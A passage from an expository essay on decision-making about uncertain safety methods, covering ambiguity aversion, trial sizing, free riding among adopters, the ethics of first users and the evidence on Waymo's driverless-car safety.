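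This argument depends on a defensible average, which an adopter facing ambiguity lacks. In the two-period example, the uncertain treatment loses its advantage if its expected success rate is 0.44 instead of 0.5, assuming the prior carries the same weight. An adopter could easily overestimate the rate by six percentage points. The argument also assumes that someone will notice a bad result and act on it, and that the first failures will do no more damage than failures of the established method.

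The case for caution has weak premises too. If the plant can refit the old valve after one failure, and that failure does only ordinary damage, a trial can lose at most s closings. An adopter who follows maximin chooses as if q were zero, and zero is no easier to defend than any other value. Keeping the old valve can also cause serious harm, since it will stay open in about ten of the next hundred surges.

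*Ethical and legal challenges in nanomedical innovations*, a review of nanomedicine research, reports the criticism that people can use the precautionary principle to support either side of an issue, depending on what they count as the hazard. It also reports that the principle is biased toward the status quo. According to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, Holm and Harris object that nobody could make scientific progress if every new technology needed proof of safety first.

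The European Commission's guidance from 2000 answers some of these objections. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone* sets out that precautionary measures should be proportional, take account of the benefits and costs of action and inaction, and be open to review as new data arrive. Someone should also be responsible for producing the missing evidence. A plant that followed this guidance would have to count the old valve's failures, and it could reasonably choose a small, reversible trial.

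A long horizon also makes the prior less important when the adopter can go back. Suppose the engineers can agree only that q is between 10% and 60%. If s = 0.9, every value in this range favors the old valve when fewer than six surges are ahead and a trial when more than 81 are. The plant needs a rule for ambiguity only between these limits, where the answer depends on which value it uses. It may be easier for the engineers to show that q is above 10% than to agree on a number.

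### Plans that new evidence overturns

An adopter who keeps a set of priors can update each one with Bayes' rule as results come in, then apply maximin to the updated set. This can lead the adopter to abandon a good plan whatever the results are, even though it seems a natural way to combine caution with learning.

Suppose the engineers agree that an all-or-nothing valve has a 94% chance of being sound. For a single surge, it is a better choice than the old valve, which works 90% of the time. Before the surge, an unfamiliar test will show them either a red or a green light. Each color is equally likely, but nobody knows whether the color is related to the flaw or, if it is, which color flawed valves tend to show.

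If all flawed valves show red, the 6% of valves that are flawed make up 12% of the red results and none of the green ones. If all flawed valves show green, the reverse is true. So whichever color a valve shows, the probability that it is sound could be anything from 88% to 100%.

Before the test, the best plan is to fit the new valve whatever the light shows, because every prior in the set gives that plan a 94% chance of success. But after either a red or a green light, the new valve's worst case falls to 88%, so the plant keeps the old one. By the standard it used before the test, the plant would be better off without the test and should even pay to avoid it. Good's theorem rules out this harm for an adopter with a single prior, because the possible posteriors average to the prior. Here they might be 88% and 100%, but they could not both be 88%.

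The plant could solve this by committing to its first plan and carrying it out even though the plan no longer looks best. It could instead judge the plan from the start by the worst case after each color. The plant would then be consistent, but it would value the new valve at 88% and keep the old one, although the new valve's chance was 94% under every prior it began with.

The problem arises only when the worst prior changes with the outcome. If the engineers are between 60% and 90% sure that a valve works in 98% of surges rather than only 50%, the 60% prior remains the most pessimistic after any sequence of closings and failures. A plant that follows maximin can then plan as if 60% were its only prior. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) studies the more general problem of choosing among several uncertain options. It finds that an adopter who dislikes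 ambiguity can still use a version of the Gittins index, but the result assumes independent options and relaxes the definition of the best plan.

### Trial size without a prior

The square-root rule for the number of trials depends on a prior. In 2016, Manski and Tetenov proposed sizing medical trials by regret instead. Under their criterion, a trial is large enough if the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment afterwards stays below a chosen limit, whatever the treatments' true effects.

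*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies this approach to a melanoma trial. The patients had cancer in a lymph node, and surgeons could remove the other nodes in the area or monitor them by ultrasound. The investigators assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to observation. They wanted an 83% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in three-year survival, with the usual 5% limit on false positives.

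The new calculation takes these steps:

1. Score each patient 1 for surviving three years and 0 for dying, and subtract 0.2 if surgery causes lymphedema, a chronic swelling that can seriously reduce quality of life.
2. Assume that doctors will use whichever treatment has the higher average score in the trial.
3. For every possible combination of survival and lymphedema rates, multiply the chance that doctors choose the worse treatment by the amount of welfare this would lose. The result is the regret.
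4. Find the smallest groups that keep the regret below the limit in every case.

The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference, which implies a limit on expected loss of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. By this standard, 244 patients in each group would have been enough, or 488 in all instead of 1,939. The conventional method requires more patients because it sets a much stricter limit on one kind of mistake than the other. It also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does, although a wrong choice between two nearly equal treatments does very little.

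The figure of 244 patients per group depends on where the limit is set. With these scores, the largest possible regret is about 0.133/√n for n patients per group. The actual trial, with four times as many patients, reduced it to about 0.0043, half the limit of 0.0085. If doctors later treat 10,000 patients, the larger trial could prevent a loss equal to about 42 deaths in the worst case, which may well justify enrolling another 1,451 patients. The limit is based on the original investigators' choices, not on how many people the result will help.

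If an adopter does count later uses, planning for the worst case requires more trials than planning with a prior. Under the square-root rule, the expected loss at each later use falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials. In the worst case, the difference is just small enough to make a mistake likely, and the loss falls only in proportion to 1/√n. When this loss is balanced against the cost of the trials, the best number of trials grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of later uses. A thousand times as many uses then justify a hundred times as many trials, compared with about 32 times as many under the square-root rule.

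### What people do in experiments

Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, tested whether people see the advantage of an uncertain option that they can learn about. Students at Tilburg University filled one bag with five red and five black poker chips. They filled a second bag while blindfolded, with ten chips from a box that held equal numbers of each color. They then chose a bag, bet on a color and won €10 if they drew a chip of that color.

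When students would draw only once, both bags offered an even chance of winning, and 7 of 31 chose the uncertain one. Others had to bet twice on the same bag, replacing the chip after the first draw and choosing a color again. With ten chips in each bag, a student who chose the uncertain bag could use the first chip as a clue and win the second bet 54.5% of the time, which raised the expected prize from €10 to €10.45. With four chips in each bag, the clue was stronger and the expected prize was €11.20. Even so, only 13 of 33 students chose the uncertain bag with ten chips, and 10 of 35 with four.

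Ambiguity aversion could explain some of these choices, especially for a gain of 45 cents. But students who understood the advantage should have chosen the uncertain bag more often when the gain was larger, and they did not. The groups were too small to show that they chose it less often. Of the 23 students who chose the uncertain bag for two bets, nine made their second bet against the evidence, for example by switching to black after winning on red.

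Further experiments showed that the difficulty went beyond noticing the opportunity.

- Trautmann and Zeckhauser made 47 students draw a chip from each bag before choosing one for a single bet. Betting on the color they had seen in the uncertain bag would raise their expected prize from €5 to €5.45, but 64% still chose the known bag.
- They offered 32 students an uncertain bag with two marbles of the same color, so that one draw would settle everything. This time, 75% chose it. The same students then faced the four-chip task, and only 31% chose the uncertain bag.
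- They gave another 32 students a prize only if two draws both matched one color. The chance of winning was 27.2% with the uncertain bag and 25% with the known one, but only 12 students chose the uncertain bag.

People therefore seem to understand an all-or-nothing trial much better than one that gives only partial evidence, as most safety trials do. In the last experiment, the students overlooked the advantage an uncertain method has when the goal is an unbroken run of successes.

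In other studies, people experimented too much instead of too little. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (Hudja and Woods, 2025), 215 American college students repeatedly drew tickets from two or three boxes. Each box had its own unknown chance of paying 50 cents, and each game lasted 25 draws on average. Under the best plan, students would have chosen a box with a lower expected payoff in only 3% to 6% of draws, but they did so in 18% to 30%. They also chose the box that was actually best less often than they would have under that plan.

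These students experimented a lot, but often not where they would learn the most. When two boxes had the same expected payoff, the best plan was to draw from the one with the shorter record. In games with two boxes, students switched to that box less than 20% of the time. They tended to stay with the box they had just used and to overreact to the last result. None of the boxes had a known payoff rate, so these students, unlike those in Tilburg, could not avoid uncertainty. A plant that already has a proven valve faces a choice more like the one in Tilburg.

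Ambiguity aversion may also explain why people experiment too little but pay too much for information that ends their uncertainty. Anderson (2012) shows that people who dislike ambiguity should behave this way. In an experiment in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, subjects valued uncertain options below their Gittins indices but paid more than they should to learn the options' true average payoffs. Ambiguity aversion may not be the full explanation, because it predicts that these mistakes should change with small changes in the mean and spread of the possible payoffs, and they did not. In Tilburg, 35% of students in a pricing task also overpaid to see one marble before betting, although Trautmann and Zeckhauser caution that they may have misunderstood the pricing.

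Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on how large the risk is. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a survey of 266 business owners and managers in coastal North Carolina, who chose between a location where experts agreed about a risk and one where they disagreed. The respondents preferred agreement when the average risk was low, but disagreement when it was above about 50%, perhaps because disagreement left room for hope. Most established safety methods rarely fail, so the people choosing them are likely to dislike ambiguity. Explaining why this aversion is a mistake can reduce it a little, as Jia, Furlong and colleagues found in *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* (2020).

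Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four language models a related choice. In 900 invented scenarios, each model could deploy a system at once or first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and a cancellation scored zero. When the evidence was a named report, OpenAI's o3 inspected it in 48% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 96%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. Models inspected more often when a problem would be more severe and, except for Opus, much less often when inspection cost more. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% raised the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. If every problem caused a failure, probability should have mattered far more, because the report would be worth 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%, but some problems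 were too minor to cause a failure. The prompts told the models that they could inspect, so the experiment does not show whether they would look for evidence unprompted.

### The US drug regulator

Viscusi and Zeckhauser accuse the US Food and Drug Administration of the same bias against uncertainty. They say it worries more about approving a harmful drug than about rejecting a useful one, because people blame it only for the first mistake. More than thirty years earlier, they had taught FDA officials decision analysis. The officials were reluctant to act on uncertain risk estimates, mainly because they did not want to be responsible for another drug like thalidomide, which was taken for morning sickness and caused severe birth defects in Europe.

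Courts may give drug companies a similar reason for caution. In a survey that Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe, 91 state judges imagined running a company that had to choose between two drugs for CAT scans. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Most judges (57%) chose the old drug, mainly because they thought the new one would expose the company to more liability if a patient died. That choice may be sensible for a company, but it means more expected patient deaths.

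Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that a regulator that almost never withdraws a drug is probably rejecting too many good ones, much as builders whose bridges never fall may be making them too strong. The FDA withdrew only about 3% of the new drugs it approved between 1975 and 1999.

A defender of the FDA can reply that there may be few withdrawals only because regulators are slow to withdraw bad drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the agency is reluctant to admit mistakes and that patients often want to keep taking a drug they already use. Despite considerable evidence linking the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, it stayed on sale in the United States after European regulators had removed it. If the FDA is slow to reverse an approval, it has good reason to grant approvals carefully. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also concede that conservative bias in the FDA's treatment of drugs is not well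 documented, and their argument simplifies how the agency decides. The FDA has also become faster, with the median time to approve a standard drug falling from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. By 2012, American approvals no longer clearly lagged behind those of other countries.

Slow withdrawal alone does not defeat the argument for uncertain drugs. In the example of a drug with an average risk of 1%, if the FDA withdraws a bad drug only half the time, the average risk after the evidence arrives is 0.68% instead of 0.35%, which is still below 1%. But if regulators also underestimated the chance of a bad drug, and the risks of 5% and 10% each had a probability of 10% instead of 5%, the average risk would be 1.7% before the evidence arrived and 1.1% afterwards. Patients would then have been safer with the known drug throughout. With the same mistaken estimate but reliable withdrawal,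 the later risk would be only 0.44%.

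## Several adopters, and who bears the cost of the first trial

Suppose that 100 gas plants, each with its own operator, have the old valve, which closes in 90% of surges. Each operator could replace it with the new valve, which has probability q of being soundly designed. It closes in every surge if the design is sound and in none if it isn't. Each operator expects one surge. The surges come one after another, and every operator learns what happened at the other plants. As before, an operator who expects all 100 surges at one plant should try the new valve if q is above 0.083, but an operator who expects only one surge should try it only if q is above 0.90.

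At q = 0.5, the first plant to try the valve loses 0.4 of a closing on average. Each of the other 99 then gains 0.05 on average, or 4.95 in all, so a trial would gain the group 4.55 closings. But the first plant does better by keeping its old valve, and every plant after it then faces the same choice with the same information. For any q between 0.083 and 0.90, no plant tries the valve, even though the group would benefit from a trial.

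*Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes the same problem among people who choose one after another. They tend to pick whatever looks best at the moment, and even those who think ahead would rather let someone else experiment, which economists call free riding.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Adopters also free ride when each would find a trial worthwhile if it were the only adopter. Suppose q = 0.6 and two plants each expect ten surges, which strike both plants at the same time.

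- A plant that tries the valve in the first surge gains 0.24 closings on average over the ten surges, whatever the other plant does.
- A plant that waits while the other tries gains 0.54. It takes no risk, and it can use a sound valve in the remaining nine surges.
- If neither ever tries, neither gains anything.

The plants would gain 0.78 between them if they agreed that one should go first. Without an agreement, each is better off if the other goes first. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither plant could do better by changing only its own. In the equilibrium where both plants follow the same plan, each tries the valve with probability 1/6 in each of the first four surges, until one of them has tried it. With six surges left, a trial no longer has a positive expected gain for the plant that runs it.

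There is then a 23% chance that neither plant ever tries the valve, although either would have tried it at once if alone. Each plant's average gain is 0.24, the same as without a neighbor, so the delay cancels the whole benefit of having someone to learn from.

A free rider does best when the others keep experimenting anyway. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) describes models in which someone who watches other people learn can keep their total loss from poor choices below a fixed limit, however many choices they make.

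### Trying a method to encourage others

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit to many people who face the same choice and can learn from one another. It identifies an incentive that works against free riding, which economists call the encouragement effect. If a success would persuade others to try the new method, the first adopter has more reason to try it, because the others' results would help with later choices.

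Suppose the established method works 56% of the time and the new method's reliability has a uniform prior. Plant A faces two surges, and plant B faces one that falls between plant A's two. Alone, plant A should keep the established method, because 56% is just above the break-even value of 55.6% for two uses. It could expect 1.113 successes if it tried the new method first, against 1.12 if it used the established method twice.

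Plant B changes this calculation. If plant A's first use succeeds, the new method's expected success rate rises to 2/3, and plant B tries it too. With both results, plant A uses the new method again if plant B succeeded and returns to the old one if plant B failed. This raises plant A's expected number of successes to 1.123, so it should now try the new method, but only because plant B will follow if the first use succeeds.

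In this example, the effect is small. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, note that free riding outweighs encouragement in Bolton and Harris's equilibrium as well as in their own. That is, the incentive to hold off because others are running trials now is stronger than the incentive to start now because others may run trials later. With the all-or-nothing valve, there is no encouragement at all, because the first plant knows everything about the design after one surge and can learn nothing more from the others' trials.

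### When one success settles the question

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, made the problem simple enough to solve with formulas. One of their examples is a group of health authorities that must each decide how many patients should get a new drug. With the payoffs rescaled, the model works as follows:

- The established method is worth a known amount, s, per year to each adopter.
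- The new method is good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good one produces successes at random times, at an average rate of λ per year for each adopter who uses it full time, and is worth 1 per year on average. A bad one never produces a success and is worth nothing.
- Every adopter sees every result and can divide its effort between the two methods.
- Later years lose weight at a rate of r per year.

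As long as no one succeeds, q falls gradually. The first success anywhere raises it to 1, and everyone adopts the new method for good.

To find the cutoff at which M adopters should stop if they act together, consider what they gain from carrying on for one more day. Using the new method costs each of them s − q per year on average. Together they produce a first success at an average rate of qMλ per year, and a success is worth (1 − s)/r to each of them. They should stop when the cost equals the benefit:

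s − q = qMλ(1 − s)/r.

Rearranging this gives the odds that the method must exceed:

q/(1 − q) > s/[(1 − s)(1 + Mλ/r)].

This is the earlier odds formula with N replaced by 1 + Mλ/r. The term λ/r is the number of successes one adopter could expect from a good method over an average horizon of 1/r years.

An adopter who counts only its own benefit has the same daily cost but adds only qλ to the rate of success. Its cutoff is therefore the one for M = 1, however many others would gain from a success. Keller and colleagues show that all trials stop at this cutoff in an equilibrium where everyone follows the same plan. There is no encouragement effect, because an adopter whose trial succeeds has nothing more to learn from the others.

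Suppose ten health authorities treat a rare cancer. In each area, the old drug cures nine patients a decade. The new drug would cure ten if it is good and none if it is bad. The authorities discount later years by 10% a year. In annual terms, s = 0.9, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. The authorities start at q = 0.6.

| | Value of q at which trials stop | Total years of use before stopping, if no success | Chance of giving up on a good drug |
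|---|---|---|---|
| One authority alone | 0.45 | 0.61 | 55% |
| Ten authorities, each for itself | 0.45 | 0.61 | 55% |
| Ten authorities together | 0.082 | 2.8 | 5.9% |

The years in the table are totals for the group. Ten authorities acting separately run no more trials in total than one would, and are just as likely to abandon a drug that works. They also learn slowly, because as q falls toward 0.45, each gives the new drug to fewer patients, hoping the others will do more. The group approaches the cutoff but never reaches it.

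Adopters would learn faster by taking turns. If each authority switches roles only a limited number of times, the total amount of testing stays the same, but the group completes it sooner. Keller and colleagues find that groups do better on average when adopters share the burden more equally.

A threat might also keep everyone experimenting. In Hörner, Klein and Rady's *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019), the adopters agree that if one of them stops trying the new method too soon, all the others will stop as well. When evidence arrives in small steps, this threat can produce as much experimentation as full cooperation. The threat fails when one success proves that the method is good, because nobody would then refuse to use it. *Bandits in the lab* (2021) reports an experiment based on Keller and colleagues' model. According to Hörner and colleagues, the participants took turns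 rather than cooperating fully, much as the simpler equilibria predict.

### When the news is a breakdown

One remarkable cure may show that a new drug works, but people more often learn how good a safety method is from its failures. Keller and Rady give the example of lithium-ion aircraft batteries, which are lighter than the older nickel–cadmium type. After a series of suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus returned to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Airbus could learn from another manufacturer's failures without having any of its own.

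In the simplest version of their model, a good machine never breaks down and a bad one breaks down at random times, so one breakdown proves that a machine is bad. Their numerical example fits a machine with a horizon of about ten years. The old machine costs 2 units a decade. A bad new one breaks down once a decade on average, at a cost of 8 units each time, and a good new one costs nothing. The table shows how likely it must be that the new machine is good before anyone should try it, and how likely before anyone will try it.

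| Who decides | Required probability that the machine is good |
|---|---|
| An adopter who ignores the value of learning | 0.75 |
| One adopter alone | 0.60 |
| Two adopters, each for itself | 0.54 |
| Two adopters together | 0.50 |
| Ten adopters together | 0.21 |
| A hundred adopters together | 0.03 |

A second adopter now lowers the threshold even if the two do not cooperate. A month without a breakdown is weak evidence that the machine is good, but it may be enough to bring the other adopter in. Their combined use then exposes a bad machine sooner. A first adopter whose early months go well can still learn from later adopters, so the encouragement effect returns. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) shows that the effect also appears when news arrives as successes, provided that a single success does not prove the machine is good.

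Encouragement only partly offsets free riding. Between 0.50 and 0.54, neither adopter tries a machine that both would gain from testing together. From 0.54 to 0.67, they test it, but less intensively than they should. Above 0.67, both use the new machine full time until one breaks down, as a cooperating pair would. Free riding is therefore a problem mainly for methods that people already doubt.

### Ways to get someone to go first

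The 100 plants could agree to test the valve at one plant and share the expected loss. At q = 0.5, each of the other 99 would have to pay the test plant only about 0.004 of a closing to cover that loss. But a plant that refuses to pay still learns the result. Ten plants would together gain 0.05 of a closing from a trial, so they could run one for their own benefit, and the other 90 would learn the result without paying. If one of the ten left, the remaining nine would only break even. At q = 0.1, a group would need at least 82 plants to gain from a trial, and a group that large is much harder to assemble. The members could keep their results secret to make others join, but any plant that still stayed out would lose the benefit of the trial.

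A government or an industry body could pay a plant to be the first user. The form of payment determines which valves the plant is willing to try.

- A fixed payment worth 0.817 of a closing makes a trial worthwhile for one plant at any q above 0.083, the group's own threshold. At q = 0.5, this is about twice what the plant needs.
- Insurance that covers the full loss from a failure makes every trial worthwhile for the plant. It would test a valve with a 1% chance of working, at an average loss to the group of 0.79 closings.
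- A prize worth 9.9 closings for a success gives the plant exactly what a sound valve is worth to the other 99. It would then try the valve at any q above 0.083, and whoever pays the prize does not need to know q.

The prize is the best of the three options if the plant knows more about the valve than the government does. But someone must commit the money in advance, because the other plants have no reason to pay once they know the result. The plant must also be able to bear the loss if the valve fails, and someone must check that any reported success is real.

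Subsidies can also make adoption less informative. Lukyanov and Zolotarev (2026), in *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption*, study later users who can see whether an earlier user adopted a technology but not how well it worked. Suppose early users have private information that is right 80% of the time, and later users want to be at least 60% sure before they adopt. Without subsidies, one adoption raises a later user's confidence from 50% to 80%. If half of all early users are paid enough to adopt regardless of what they know, one adoption raises it only to 60%. If subsidies cover more than half, seeing an adoption no longer persuades later users to adopt. The government could publish who was eligible, and in some cases the best policy is to identify only some of them. Publishing how well the technology worked would address the problem more directly, but in this model those results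 arrive too late.

If every plant has to report its failures, a flawed valve can do much less damage. Suppose q is 0.95, so that each plant would adopt the valve without encouragement. If the design is flawed, the group loses 0.9 of a closing when the first plant reports the failure, and 90 closings when each plant has to discover the flaw for itself.

But reporting also makes free riding easier. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) analyzes two adopters who take turns choosing a method and see each other's choices. If the results are also public, the two stop after as many unsuccessful trials as one adopter would run alone, which is generally too few. If the results are private, the adopters always run at least that many, and when neither randomizes, they run between one and two times the number that is best for the pair.

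In one such equilibrium, each adopter runs as many trials as it would alone, then reveals its results by continuing or stopping. An adopter with poor results may also keep using the method so that the other adopter, believing those trials succeeded, runs more of its own. Renault and colleagues assume that a bad method produces no successes, not that it causes accidents, so their result doesn't justify hiding a safety valve's failures. But it suggests that a regulator who requires reporting may also have to pay for the first trial.

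The regulator could order one plant to fit the valve. This guarantees a trial, but the regulator has to estimate q without seeing whether any plant would choose to take the risk. Ordering all 100 plants to fit the valve before the first surge would be worse, because none could learn from another and q would have to be above 0.90.

When only the regulator sees the results, it may not need to give orders. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) describes a 2014 proposal by Kremer and colleagues in which someone in this position recommends a method to each user in turn. Users follow the advice because, given what they know, the recommended method has the highest expected reward.

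Suppose the plants do not know their place in the order and cannot see one another's results. The regulator tells the first plant to fit the new valve, then recommends it to the other 99 only if it worked. A plant that receives this recommendation might be the first, but is much more likely to be one of the 99 that benefit from a successful trial. The probability that the valve will work for it is

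100q/(1 + 99q).

At q = 0.5, this probability is 99%, so the plant follows the advice. The probability exceeds 90% whenever q is above 0.083, so recommendations alone can achieve what full cooperation would. The recommendations stop working if the first plant learns that it is first, because it then knows that its valve has only a 50% chance of closing.

### Whether others' gains can justify the first user's loss

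When one plant faces all 100 surges, its gains from a sound valve can make up for its loss in the first surge. When the surges strike 100 different plants, one plant bears the loss and the others receive the gains, but the odds formula still adds them together. If the first user is a patient, the formula can justify giving that patient a treatment everyone expects to be worse than the usual one.

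One defense of the sum is that everyone might accept it in advance. If the 100 plants draw lots to decide which goes first, each has a 1% chance of losing 0.4 of a closing on average and a 99% chance of gaining 0.05. Each plant's expected gain before the draw is therefore 0.0455. The sum also includes the harm from keeping the old valve, which would fail at about ten of the 100 plants.

However, the people who bear the first trial may never have taken part in a fair draw. The trial may instead fall on the sickest patient, the poorest town or the people living near the plant whose manager was most eager to try the method. Even after a fair draw, someone has to ask the person selected to accept an expected loss, and that person can reasonably object that the 99 gains go to other people.

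One way to respect the objection is to require that no user be worse off in expectation than with the established method. The first user's chance of success changes from s to q, so the rule allows a trial only if

q ≥ s.

This threshold is for a single use and does not depend on the number of later users. With s = 0.9, the first user must have at least a 90% chance of success whether 100 people or a million would benefit from the result. If each plant expected ten surges of its own, it could count its own later gains, but not anyone else's, and the threshold would be 0.47.

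Doctors who run clinical trials face the same conflict, because they owe each patient the best available care. A trial would clearly respect this duty if the evidence for the two treatments were exactly balanced, but almost any new result would upset that balance. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), Benjamin Freedman proposed a less fragile standard called clinical equipoise, which exists when experts disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers one treatment may then still enroll patients, as long as the trial could help settle the disagreement.

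Suppose the old treatment works 90% of the time, half the experts think the new one works 95% of the time, and the other half think it works 80% of the time. A trial would meet Freedman's standard, even though the experts' average estimate for the new treatment is 87.5%, which is below the old treatment's rate. If all the experts put the new treatment's chance of working at 50%, a trial would not meet the standard. Clinical equipoise therefore allows somewhat more than the single-use rule, but only when experts disagree. Because it does not depend on the number of later patients, it can rule out a small trial that would help a great many people.

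Consent can justify exposing someone to a risk that brings them no medical benefit. Healthy volunteers in early drug trials, for example, may accept such risks for the sake of later patients. But a person can consent to being first only if they know that they are first and what the chances are, and the recommendation scheme works only if the regulator hides this information. The regulator could ask all 100 plants to approve the scheme beforehand, but a manager's approval is not consent from the people who live beside the pipe.

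The later users could instead compensate the first. The first user needs s − q on average, and the others can expect to gain q(1 − s) each. With N users in all, the others can afford the payment if

(N − 1)q(1 − s) ≥ s − q,

which is the odds formula again in another form. If the later users actually pay, a trial that benefits the group need not leave anyone worse off in expectation. If they could pay but do not, the first user is simply worse off.

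At q = 0.5, the group could pay the test plant 0.8 of a closing if the valve fails and nothing if it works, an average of 0.4. It should collect the money before the trial, because the other plants will have little wish to contribute after a failure, when there is no new valve to pay for.

A plant can recover the cost of a failed valve, but money cannot compensate a person killed by the failure. A large payment may also attract the people who need the money most, and they may accept a risk that others would refuse. Reducing the first user's loss is better where possible. If a plant can run the new valve beside the old one, a trial meets the rule that nobody should be worse off at any value of q, and only the cost of the extra valve is left to share.

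## Automated vehicles as a worked case

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Regulators know how often human drivers have fatal crashes, but not how often these cars will. Deciding how many more driverless cars to allow means choosing between human driving, the established method, and a new one whose failures may be too rare to count even after hundreds of millions of miles.

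### The established rate and the horizon

In this case, each mile of driving is one use and each death is a failure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, uses US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so s for human drivers is 0.9999999891 per mile.

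This average covers all types of vehicles and roads. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the average rate, so excluding them would lower the human death rate and make it harder for an automated system to beat. Kalra and Paddock also report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A passenger whose alternative is a sober driver should therefore use a higher value of s.

The horizon depends on whose driving the decision covers. According to Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. At the 2013 death rate, about 35,000 people would die in that much driving. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace they drive about 200 million miles a year, and about two people would die if humans drove that far. Even a perfect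 system would save only about two lives a year in a fleet of this size, but about 35,000 if it replaced every driver in the country.

### How much driving would prove safety

Using the formula for failure-free trials, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

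Even a safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so they also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their death rate. If the rate is close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that they are safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test an injury rate.

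A good fleet can fail the 275-million-mile test, just as a good valve could fail its test. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate has a 55% chance of passing the test, which allows no deaths. The chance rises to 75% if the test allows one death over 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars were safe before release. Waymo has since come within 4 million miles of the 275 million, but it accumulated those miles by putting its cars into service first.

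### The record by mid-2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, the five areas where it has driven most. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
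| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The improvement varies with the kind of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures were 93 and 7. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo's cars had 88.

This evidence is strong for injuries. It comes from about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

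Comparing the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of crashes among human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The company avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. According to Waymo, a peer-reviewed 2025 study of its first 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent car models. Neither study is fully independent, but Waymo must report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes the data others would need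 to repeat its analysis.

The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Good results on these roads are only weak evidence that the cars would be safe on mountain roads in winter.

The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's cars would fall just short of the 95% standard. A single death would raise the upper limit on their death rate to 1.75 per 100 million miles, 60% above the human rate.

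Comparing death rates also requires deciding which deaths to count. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The national death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison would probably have to include this one.

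The injury record gives indirect evidence about deaths. If deaths fell by the same 95% as serious crashes, the death rate would be about 0.06 per 100 million miles. But an automated system might avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people. Because the cars share their software, all of them could have such a fault. Waymo's low injury rate had not ruled out the fault that led it to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

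### Evidence from the design

An assessor may have reasons to expect a car to be safe before it drives on public roads. For example, engineers could add a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, and check that system by conventional methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to combine such evidence with miles driven.

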